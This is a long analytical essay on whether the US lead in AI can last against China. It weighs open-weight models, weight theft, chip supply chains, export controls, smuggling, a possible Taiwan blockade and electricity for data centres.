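Downloading an open-weight model helps the nearest rival much less than more distant ones, because the best open models are already months behind the best closed ones. Chinese companies developed most of the best open-weight models, and American companies can download those too. Developers can also stop publishing their weights. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed, and according to Epoch AI, Meta has backed away from its earlier commitment to open weights.

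Theft would help a follower far more, because a follower that stole the weights of the leader's newest model would reach the frontier as soon as it could run the model, without paying for the training. It could also distil the model with full access to its probabilities, and no company could cut off that access. Theft helps only the follower, since the leader has nothing better to steal. But, as with a download, the thief would still need its own chips, and its own research to make the next model, so after a single theft its lag would start growing again from zero.

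How often this could happen depends on how well laboratories guard their weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report, Sella Nevo and colleagues identified 38 kinds of attack and defined five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the best-resourced state hackers. They concluded that reaching that level would take several years and much more investment. A leader without it could lose its advantage in models through a single successful theft, no matter how much more compute it has.

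The known incidents are less dramatic. Abiri mentions the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights in March 2023, which led to many derived models, and a breach at OpenAI that year that exposed details of its AI development. LLaMA was not at the frontier, and the OpenAI breach exposed ideas rather than a finished model.

### Does any lead last?

Abiri, a law professor, argues that countries gain little by dropping safety rules to get ahead in AI, because rivals catch up within months. He points out that the American lead over China on the MATH test shrank from 24.3 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 1.6 a year later, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. He also notes that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022.

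Test scores and falling training costs both overstate how fast a lead disappears. Scores on a test like MATH bunch together near the top. Cheaper training makes the leader's old models easy to match, but it also cuts the cost of the leader's next one. Abiri is right that the advantage amounts to months. But American models have led by an average of about seven months since 2023, so followers have kept pace without catching up.

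The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue the opposite about weapons in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, a 2019 article in the journal *International Security*. They say modern weapons have become too complex for a rival to copy from plans or samples. Much of the necessary knowledge lies in the experience of large teams, and small errors in one part can ruin the whole. Germany had ships comparable to Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* about three years after it entered service in 1906. But China struggled for decades to match the American F-22 fighter despite extensive spying, and had particular trouble with engines.

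Some parts of AI are easier to copy than others. A thief who copies a model's weights gets a perfect working model, whereas nobody can duplicate a jet engine that way. The ability to produce the next model is harder to copy, like the F-22, because it depends on experienced teams and enormous, delicate equipment. Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore applies better to a lead in making models than to a lead in having one. It also applies to weapons that contain AI, since an army that copied the software would still have to build the weapon.

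Britain's industrial lead is a useful test because Britain tried hard to protect it. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843, but people got around these laws. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for the United States in 1789 and helped build a water-powered spinning mill in Rhode Island from memory.

Copying alone did not put the United States ahead, and Britain remained the larger manufacturer for most of the next century. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimates that Britain still made 23 per cent of the world's manufactures in 1880, against 15 per cent for the United States. By 1913 the American share had risen to 32 per cent and the British share had fallen to 14. The United States had a much larger home market and more raw materials than Britain. Like Germany, it did especially well in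 newer industries such as electrical equipment and chemicals.

Britain's experience suggests that secrecy cannot preserve a lead permanently. It is less encouraging for a follower in AI, because the United States had greater resources than Britain when it overtook it, whereas today the leader in AI has more of the main resource, compute.

### From catching up to overtaking

In Gan's equation, what a follower learns from the leader falls to zero as the gap closes. The gains from distillation, hiring for known methods, and theft also fall to zero, because nobody can copy a model that doesn't exist yet. To get ahead, the follower has to invent faster than the leader or use more compute. Catching up still helps, since a follower that is level needs only one important discovery to take the lead. Lambert thinks open models could win this way if, for instance, someone made training a hundred times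 cheaper, but he expects them to stay six to nine months behind.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a repeating cycle in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead by developing a new kind of model, and others then work out how it did so. The researchers divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. Open models took 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models and 4.8 months in the present era of agents, and the researchers conclude that the time halves with every era.

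Three eras are a small sample for a trend, and the last figure depends on which model the count starts from. Cloutier and colleagues measure 4.8 months from Claude Opus 4.5, but open models took 6 months to pass GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the study's tests. More importantly, the first model of an era is old by the time followers match it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, three days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Followers could therefore match each breakthrough faster than the last and still never lead.

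### When the leader withholds its best model

A leader can also make its best model harder to copy by keeping it from the public. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Rivals without access can't distil the model, but they can still steal it or make the same discoveries themselves. The leader also gives up income and the chance to learn from customers.

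About two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which nearly matched it by scaling01's estimate. That was far too little time for OpenAI to copy Anthropic's work, so it must have been making similar progress on its own, and secrecy does little to slow a rival that is already at the frontier.

Chinese laboratories took longer, and how much longer depends on the test. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 about three months after Mythos Preview. In August, Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests than Fable 5, the comparable model that Anthropic had released to the public in June. They still preferred Fable for their own work and warned that developers can train for public benchmarks. On Raschka's index, Chinese laboratories needed about seven months to catch up.

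These scores measure general ability, but Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and Kimi K3 was far behind it in hacking. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by six to seven months. At that pace, open-weight models would reach about the level of April's closed models in the autumn. But Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, so it is unclear whether any Chinese model has matched it.

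Defenders used the delay. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers had access to Mythos Preview and fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

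## Chips as a bottleneck and the places that make them

A follower can copy a method or download a model, but it can't get a chip factory that way. An advanced AI chip goes through five difficult steps before it reaches a data centre, and a few non-Chinese companies dominate each step.

### From design to data centre

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. *Logic dies* do the arithmetic, stacks of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM) feed them data, and a densely wired base called an interposer connects the two.

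The United States dominates chip design through Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Huawei is also a capable designer, so design is probably the easiest step to enter. Nvidia's software is harder to copy because programmers have built on it since 2007. Epoch AI judges Huawei's equivalent far less mature, so Huawei's chips probably do less useful work than their specifications suggest.

The Netherlands dominates lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon with light. Finer circuits need shorter wavelengths, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. The machines make this light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, and ASML and its suppliers took decades to get this working. The Dutch government doesn't let ASML sell these machines to China. Chinese manufacturers use an older type, which can print the finest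 circuits only by exposing the same layer several times. This is slower, costs more and causes more faults. Epoch AI doubts that China will have advanced machines of its own before 2030.

Taiwan dominates fabrication. According to CEPA, a research institute that studies transatlantic policy, TSMC's chips underpin virtually every frontier model. Fabrication is hard to copy because one fault can ruin a die, and manufacturers learn to avoid faults mainly through experience. If faults fall at random, the share of good dies is

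yield = e^(−D·A)

where A is the area of a die and D the number of faults per unit of area. With one fault per five square centimetres, 26 per cent of dies measuring 665 square millimetres would work, and 45 per cent of dies measuring 400. Those are the sizes of Huawei's dies in 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because it now relies more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, whose process is less reliable than TSMC's.

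South Korea dominates high-bandwidth memory through SK Hynix and Samsung, with the American company Micron third. The makers stack thin memory dies and wire them together vertically. Chinese memory is about two generations behind. TSMC also leads in packaging, where it mounts logic and memory on an interposer that connects them. Packages are getting bigger, and a single bad connection can waste all the good dies inside.

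Even with enough money, a new chip plant takes years to bring into production. TSMC announced its first advanced American factory, in Arizona, in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. This took four and a half years even though TSMC is the most experienced manufacturer in the world and had American subsidies. CEPA reports that TSMC, despite investing more than $50 billion, still warns that capacity is tight.

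### American export controls

The United States can restrict chips from Taiwan because its rules also cover foreign products that rely on American technology. Since October 2022, it has banned sales to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's 2020 A100, as McGuire explains in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Other rules restrict chipmaking machines, Chinese chip designers' use of foreign factories and, since December 2024, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold on its own.

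The government has since changed its rules several times on how powerful a chip China may buy. In April 2025 it blocked Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, according to Feith, of the Hudson Institute. It allowed the H20 again in July. Fortune (2025) reported that about two weeks later Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors", which the company denied. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

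By the end of May, the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). But the entries in the U.S. records carry the label "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July an American official told Congress that only a very small quantity had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

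The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers rented chips. Earlier controls covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so a Chinese company could train a model on banned chips in Malaysia. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. McGuire put the largest data centre of late 2025 at about 275,000 H200s, each with the same processing power as an H100.

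Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though American companies with data centres there are exempt. It formally repeals a Biden-era worldwide licensing scheme that the government stopped enforcing in 2025. In the meantime, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

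### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

A chipmaker's total output of compute is the number of chips it makes times the performance of each. Epoch AI estimates the number and the total for 2026, using the H100 as its unit, and dividing one by the other gives the average performance:

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| Average performance, in H100s | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
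| Total, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

Huawei therefore makes just under 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range. It would have to make 39 million chips of the present quality to match Nvidia. McGuire, who assumed in December 2025 that Huawei could make 2 million chips in 2026, also arrived at about 4 per cent.

The gap may be wider for training. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C did 60 per cent of the work of an H100, although it has about 80 per cent of the processing power on paper. If all of Huawei's chips fell short by that much, their total would be equivalent to 660,000 H100s, or less than 3 per cent of Nvidia's total.

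The gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips may be narrower for inference. Chips running a model for users often spend more time moving data than calculating. Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's 950DT, but Epoch AI estimates that the two may move about equal amounts of data per dollar.

Huawei also makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system has 72 in one rack. If Nvidia's best chip is five times as powerful, as McGuire estimated for late 2025, Huawei's 384 chips match about 77 of Nvidia's, so the two systems are about equally powerful. But each Huawei system needs more than five times as many chips. On McGuire's most generous assumptions, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 of these systems by 2027, compared with nearly 300,000 for Nvidia.

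Memory is currently the main limit on Huawei's chip production. About a third of the chips it makes in 2026 use foreign memory, which is either smuggled or drawn from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. Half use a slower Chinese type. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 in 2028.

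By 2028 the performance of the chips will matter more, because Nvidia will get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers made that year, it would have about as much as Nvidia but would produce only a ninth as much computing power. With Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

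Much of the weakness of each Chinese chip comes from lithography. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until at least 2030. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking layers of logic, but its first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

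*В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (Открытые системы, 2026) reports that Huawei has since brought forward the Ascend 960DT, a training chip with about twice the performance of its predecessor, by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027. That should narrow the gap per chip for a while. But *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei admits it can't make enough chips to meet demand, and a better design would not relieve a shortage of memory.

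### Smuggled and rented chips

China has about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which is more than Huawei could have supplied. Much of China's other computing power comes from Nvidia, which had 90 per cent of the Chinese market before the export controls, according to Epoch AI.

Some chips reached China despite export controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how TSMC made about 3 million dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, enough to match the computing power of about a million H100s. RAND considered this far more important than smuggling, which involved tens of thousands of chips at the time, even by the highest estimates.

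Newer estimates of smuggling are much higher. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis says its data show that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so 1.5 gigawatts could power roughly a million H100s, more than Huawei's whole output for 2026. The figure comes from one firm, but criminal cases also point to a large trade. Anthropic notes that American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China.

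Renting chips was easier, and often legal. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access a "path of least resistance" for companies that the controls were meant to stop. The November rule has already had an effect. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since then.

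### Do the controls preserve the lead?

Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has closed the loopholes, and Chinese laboratories take until 2029 or 2030 to match what American laboratories can do in 2028. In the second, the loopholes remain open, and Chinese laboratories are only months behind and sell cheap AI from data centres around the world. Neither scenario is based on a forecasting method, and Anthropic would gain customers in the first.

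China's shortage of computing power is a better argument for the controls. McGuire points out that DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, and he calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated in March that the January rule could let in up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power that China could produce this year. By Epoch AI's higher estimate of Huawei's output, those chips would provide about as much computing power as Huawei produces in a year, which is still a great deal.

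Critics say the controls drive China to build its own chip industry. ITIF (2025), a technology policy institute, argues that American chipmakers lose income they need for research, and cites the $5.5 billion that Nvidia said the H20 restrictions cost it. Nvidia and the Chinese government both want the controls removed. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that "export control was a failure" (transcribed in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure*). Chinese experts in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, expect American pressure to speed up the move to Chinese chips.

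Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. Tom's Hardware cites estimates that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could fall from 66 per cent in 2024 to about 8 per cent, and that Chinese suppliers would win half of the high-end market in 2026. But if imports fell, Chinese suppliers' share would rise even if they made no more chips than before. Anthropic says China launched its main chip programmes years before the controls began.

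Washington approved sales of H200 chips to China in 2026. Few had arrived by July, and the Institute for Security and Technology saw no sign that the sales were changing China's push for its own chips. So the controls may have strengthened that push at first, but lifting them now, as critics propose, probably wouldn't end it.

Another objection is that better methods make up for missing chips. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, writes that some experts thought the United States was three years or more ahead when the chip export controls began in October 2022. By July 2026, Chow writes, the lead seemed to have shrunk to weeks. Most measurements still show a lag of months, with no steady fall since 2023. American laboratories can use efficient methods too, and Chinese laboratories also save compute through distillation.

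The total may also be the wrong measure. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but argued that what matters is whether China can gather enough of them for at least one leading developer. At typical efficiency, a training run as large as Grok 4's would take about 160,000 H100s for three months. Huawei's output for 2026 could supply five such runs at once. But the computing power used for frontier training grows about fivefold a year, so the equivalent run two years later would need 4 million H100s. Pooling chips could therefore keep one Chinese laboratory close for a year or two, but not much longer unless production grew far faster than Epoch AI expects.

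CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* takes the middle view that export controls cannot stop China and can slow it only if the United States limits smuggling and keeps Huawei and SMIC from offering a good alternative to Nvidia.

The next two years should help settle the argument. Once Huawei runs out of foreign memory, its output will show how fast Chinese industry is growing. If it uses only Chinese parts and still makes several times as much compute as Epoch AI predicts, the critics are right about self-sufficiency. The November rule also tests the claim about efficiency. If Chinese laboratories lose much of their rented compute and are still the same number of months behind in 2028, compute matters less than Anthropic thinks. If the lag doubles, the controls probably work, although American companies are also making distillation harder, which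 could lengthen the lag by itself.

### If Taiwan stopped shipping chips

Despite its lead, the United States is also vulnerable in this supply chain, because American laboratories get most of their chips from TSMC factories in Taiwan. China claims the island, which lies less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese coast.

Chips already in data centres would keep working for years after a blockade began, though their owners would struggle to replace any that failed. Better software would also let those chips do more over time. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the AI computing power that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025.

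A halt in chip production would slow the growth of computing capacity. The world's total capacity passed that of 15 million H100s by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and Nvidia alone is adding another 23 million this year. If capacity would otherwise grow by a factor of 3.3 a year, a complete one-year halt would leave owners with 30 per cent of the compute they expected, and a two-year halt with 9 per cent.

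At that rate of growth, the world would have about 50 million H100s' worth of compute at the end of 2026. If the United States held 72 per cent of it and China 10 per cent, they would have 36 million and 5 million. If Taiwan then stopped shipping chips, no other country filled the gap, and Huawei kept adding 880,000 a year, China would gain ground slowly. After three years, the American advantage would have fallen from about seven times China's compute to just under five times. If Huawei instead doubled its output every year, China would catch up early in the fifth year. That seems optimistic, since a war would probably also cut off the smuggled Nvidia chips and Korean memory that China uses now.

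A war could do more lasting harm than a blockade. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so a blockade could stop its chip factories without damaging them, and they could restart when shipping resumed. If bombing destroyed the factories or their engineers fled, replacing them would take years. Fighting near Taiwan could also disrupt shipments of memory chips from South Korea.

TSMC's Arizona plants reduce this dependence on Taiwan less than their size suggests. The first plant uses an older process than the one used for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. TSMC planned to begin production at a more advanced second plant in 2027. The first Arizona wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, made in 2025, had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging, and such wafers would be of little use during a blockade. Amkor began building a packaging plant in Arizona in 2025 and expected to start production in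 2028. Intel packages advanced chips in New Mexico, but designers would have to adapt their chips to its methods.

Once American plants can finish a chip, even a small output would make a large difference. A tenth of Nvidia's 2026 production would provide as much computing power as 2.3 million H100s, or 2.6 times as much as Huawei's production. At that level of output, American compute would grow far more slowly than it does today, but the United States would still add more than China, provided it could get enough memory from South Korea or Micron.

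## Electric power and where data centres are built

A cargo plane can carry thousands of AI chips to any country, but the data centre that houses them can't move and may need as much electricity as a city. Some people therefore think that power, even more than chips, will tie the lead in AI to particular countries. Their argument has four premises:

1. Frontier AI needs gigawatts of electric power.
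2. Few places can supply gigawatts, and power is hard to bring in from elsewhere.
3. Developers can't avoid the problem by splitting the work among small sites or moving it to another country.
4. The government of the country where a data centre stands controls what the data centre produces.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If developers could train a model on a hundred small sites, for example, a shortage of large ones would hardly matter. But the argument fails sooner if AI needs much less power or if power is easy to get, and both depend on engineering and money.

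### A one-gigawatt campus

A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI's campus in Abilene will need roughly that much. One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips draws up to about 1.2 kilowatts, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a running list of findings, attributes about 40 per cent of a site's power to such chips. Other processors, networking, cooling and electrical losses take the rest. A site needs about 3 kilowatts in total for each chip, so a gigawatt can run about 330,000 chips.

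Frontier training will soon require about that scale. Epoch AI expects the largest training run of late 2027 to need computing power equal to about 2.5 million H100s. At the average performance of the chips Nvidia is making in 2026, that would take about 640,000 chips and roughly two gigawatts of power.

A developer following the leaders can manage with much less power. Going by Epoch AI's estimate of the computing used to train DeepSeek's R1, about 2,000 H100s could have done it in two months, on less than 3 megawatts. R1 is almost two years old, and its successors need far more, but the example shows that the developers who need gigawatts are mainly those who want to be first or to serve a great many users.

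### The power bill

A 1-gigawatt data-centre campus running at full power all year would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity (1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours). At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what many large American data centres pay, this would cost about $530 million a year.

The Abilene campus itself costs $32 billion. If the equipment stays useful for five years, the owner uses up $6.4 billion of capital a year, about 12 times the power bill. Even a large change in the price of electricity therefore has a modest effect on the total:

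| Price per kilowatt-hour | Power bill per year | Change in power and capital costs combined |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | $0.26 billion | 4 per cent lower |
| 6 cents | $0.53 billion | – |
| 12 cents | $1.05 billion | 8 per cent higher |
| 30 cents | $2.63 billion | 30 per cent higher |

Newer sites may cost even more to build. OpenAI's Stargate programme has a budget of $500 billion for a little over 9 gigawatts, or about $55 billion per gigawatt. At that cost per gigawatt, electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour would make up less than 5 per cent of the yearly cost.

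Delay is much more expensive than electricity. If a finished campus stands idle for a month, its owner loses about $530 million of the equipment's useful life, as much as a year's electricity costs. Paying double for power over five years would cost an extra $2.6 billion, about as much as five months of delay. So a company that can have expensive power today should usually take it rather than wait six months for cheap power. A company that waits could reduce the loss by buying its chips later, but it would still give up the income, and its rivals would get the chips.

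CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats "speed-to-power", the time a site needs to get electricity, as the central principle of the market. Elon Musk's company advertised that it built its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days. It ran the site on dozens of portable gas turbines (Horton, 2026, *AI is going to run out of power*).

### Which countries have enough

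American AI data centres will together need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, according to Epoch AI, which compared the upper figure with the average output of five countries' power stations in 2024. The last column gives the same comparison for Microsoft's Fairwater, the largest single data centre that Epoch AI knew to be planned in late 2025:

| Country | 30 gigawatts, as a share of average output | 3.3 gigawatts (Fairwater) |
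|---|---|---|
| China | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| United States | 5% | 0.5% |
| Japan | 25% | 2.5% |
| France | 50% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 90% | 9% |

Britain would need to nearly double its electricity supply to host an AI industry as large as America's. France could power the biggest campus on Epoch AI's list with a twentieth of the electricity it generates, which is less than it already exports. Limited electricity therefore prevents most countries from hosting a large share of the world's AI, but it does not prevent a rich, medium-sized country from hosting one frontier laboratory.

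Even a country with enough electricity may not have it in the right place. Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment, and a campus needs its whole gigawatt at one site. High-voltage lines can carry power a long way with small losses, but building them takes years. Mytton's *AI's power problem* gives the example of Britain, which can't always use the power from its wind farms in northern Scotland because the grid lacks the lines to carry it south. In the United States, data centre builders have gone to states such as Texas, which have plenty of natural gas and fewer rules.

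A data centre can be far from its users. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to get from Texas to New York, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand words. So a builder can choose a site for its power supply.

### Where the compute is

Almost three-quarters of the computing power in the world's advanced AI clusters was in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute. Databases of such clusters rely on public reports and cover only a fraction of the total. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, warns that the Chinese figures are lower bounds.

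A newer method gives a similar answer. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so customs records show where most of them go. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses these records to estimate that the United States accounts for 72 per cent of new computing power since 2022 and China for about 10 per cent (including the chips it makes itself), leaving about 18 per cent for everyone else. 何 reports that the American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

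Customs records can miss the final leg of a chip's shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling, which would make China's true share somewhat larger than recorded.

A country needs a good supply of power to host a lot of AI, but power alone is not enough. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States but has about a seventh as much AI computing power. American companies have the money to buy chips, and export controls keep many of those chips out of China.

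### What holds up American data centres

American electricity demand grew by less than 1 per cent a year for two decades, according to Anthropic, so utilities had little practice at expanding quickly. A large customer must now wait while the utility studies whether its lines can carry the extra load. The magazine Works in Progress reports that the median wait for a grid connection rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months.

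Planners' worst-case assumptions lengthen the wait for a grid connection. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* explains that planners expect every large customer to draw full power at the same time, so they require new lines and substations for a peak that rarely occurs. They treat even a data centre's own generators and batteries as possible extra load. Grid operators are cautious because they must maintain supply to existing customers. A utility also risks a blackout if it connects a data centre too early, while the data centre's owner bears most of the cost of a delay.

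Equipment is scarce as well. A large site needs high-voltage transformers to step the grid's voltage down to a level the site can use. Manufacturers used to deliver them in 24 to 30 months and now take four or five years, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. China is the largest producer of this kind of equipment, so American builders depend partly on their country's main rival. Large gas turbines often take more than five years to arrive.

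The manufacturers have been slow to expand because they worry that demand from AI customers will fall short, as demand did in the last boom. Horton, who worked on energy policy in the British government, says American companies added more than 200 gigawatts of power stations between 2000 and 2005, but the expected demand never came. ABB, one of the largest makers of transformers, then closed factories and cut a tenth of its transformer staff.

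These shortages have delayed a lot of construction. Companies planned to open 12 gigawatts of data centres in the United States in 2026, but according to a Bloomberg report that Horton cites, builders had started work on only a third of that. NYU DRI says that the utility AEP Ohio paused all new data-centre connections because its grid could not handle the load.

Generating enough power is also a problem. The operator of the Texas grid forecasts that supply won't meet demand in the summer of 2028. In 2025, PJM, which runs the largest American grid, failed to buy as much future generating capacity as it expected to need.

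Many companies have responded by generating electricity on their own sites, usually from gas. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect that by 2028 on-site power will supply more than half of the new data centres built each year. In June 2026 the grid still supplied most new data centres.

### Local opposition

On-site turbines are noisy and pollute the air nearby. Electricity prices have risen sharply in states with many data centres, such as Virginia, so people who live far from a site may object to it too.

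In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York issued an order halting new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, in the best-known response to these complaints. The state has not yet decided whether the order covers a 500-megawatt project near the land of the Tonawanda Seneca, who are fighting the project in court with the Sierra Club, an environmental group (AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*). The newsletter Faster, Please! lists an August report of lawsuits that call such bans unconstitutional.

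A ban in one state mostly moves construction to another, and the largest sites were already going to Texas and the Midwest. But in March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national ban on new data centres above 20 megawatts. A site of that size can run fewer than 7,000 Blackwell chips, so the ban would stop every new frontier campus in the country.

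In early December, the US House passed a bill that would make permits easier to get and charge data centres more for grid power. President Trump said he would sign it. The higher charges might reduce opposition to data centres at little cost to the builders, since electricity is a small part of their spending.

### China's growing supply

Ma, a writer on Chinese technology, reports that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51. *Leaders are hoping it will make up for its weakness in chips* reports that China added more than 500 gigawatts in 2025, bringing its total capacity to 3,800. It forecasts that China will add six times as much as the United States over the next five years.

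These figures overstate how much electricity China gains, because capacity is the most a plant can produce and much of the new capacity is wind and solar. Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War* reports 434 gigawatts of new wind and solar capacity in 2025. Chinese wind and solar farms average about a sixth of their capacity over a year, so these additions would supply about 70 gigawatts, still more than twice the 30 gigawatts that all the world's AI data centres could draw at the end of 2025.

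Chinese data centres pay about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to official figures, which is half what many American ones pay. At a campus like Abilene, that price would cut power and capital costs by only 4 per cent. China's more important advantage is that builders can get power quickly. When Ma toured China's AI centres in 2025, people there treated electricity as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). The government also sets household prices separately, so residents have less reason to fear that a data centre will raise their bills.

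In China, electricity can cost as little as 5 cents per kilowatt-hour in western provinces such as Ningxia and Gansu, compared with 25 cents in Beijing or Shanghai, according to Fortune (2026). The government's "East Data, West Compute" policy has encouraged companies to build data centres in the west and send them work from the coast.

### Will power cost the United States its lead?

Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, three times what the world's data centres will need. Chris Wood, an analyst at the bank Jefferies, told Fortune that China has "basically unlimited access to cheap energy" while the United States faces a "massive energy bottleneck". OpenAI has urged the White House to add 100 gigawatts of capacity a year, about twice the recent American rate. OpenAI would benefit from this, but American data centre sites do face delays.

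Horton thinks the worst shortage will come in the 2030s. She cites a projection that American AI data centres will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 in 2030. At that pace they would need 500 gigawatts by 2035, about as much as all American power stations now produce on average. She argues that unless companies invest in power equipment now, the growth of American AI will slow without anyone having chosen this.

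The starting figure of 5 gigawatts looks too low. If the world's AI data centres could draw 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and three-quarters of that capacity was in the United States, the American total was already about 22. The 5 and the 22 may not measure the same thing, since a site rarely uses all of its capacity. But if 22 is closer, the United States would have to add about 9 gigawatts a year to reach the 50 that Anthropic expected it to need by 2028. That is hard but not absurd, since the country adds about 50 gigawatts of capacity of all kinds each year. Reaching 500 by 2035 would be far harder.

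Epoch AI argued the opposite in a December 2025 article, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* It said that gas, solar power and flexible demand could fill the gap, and that companies that spend so much on chips will pay whatever the electricity costs. The cost of the Abilene campus supports the second point. It is less certain that the supply can arrive in time, and that depends on the power source.

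**Gas** is the main choice at present because it is fairly cheap and can supply power day and night. Builders who can't wait five years for a large turbine can buy many small ones. These burn more fuel for the same power, but the builders can afford it at the prices they charge for computing. Horton reports that waits for portable turbines are also getting longer as more data centres order them.

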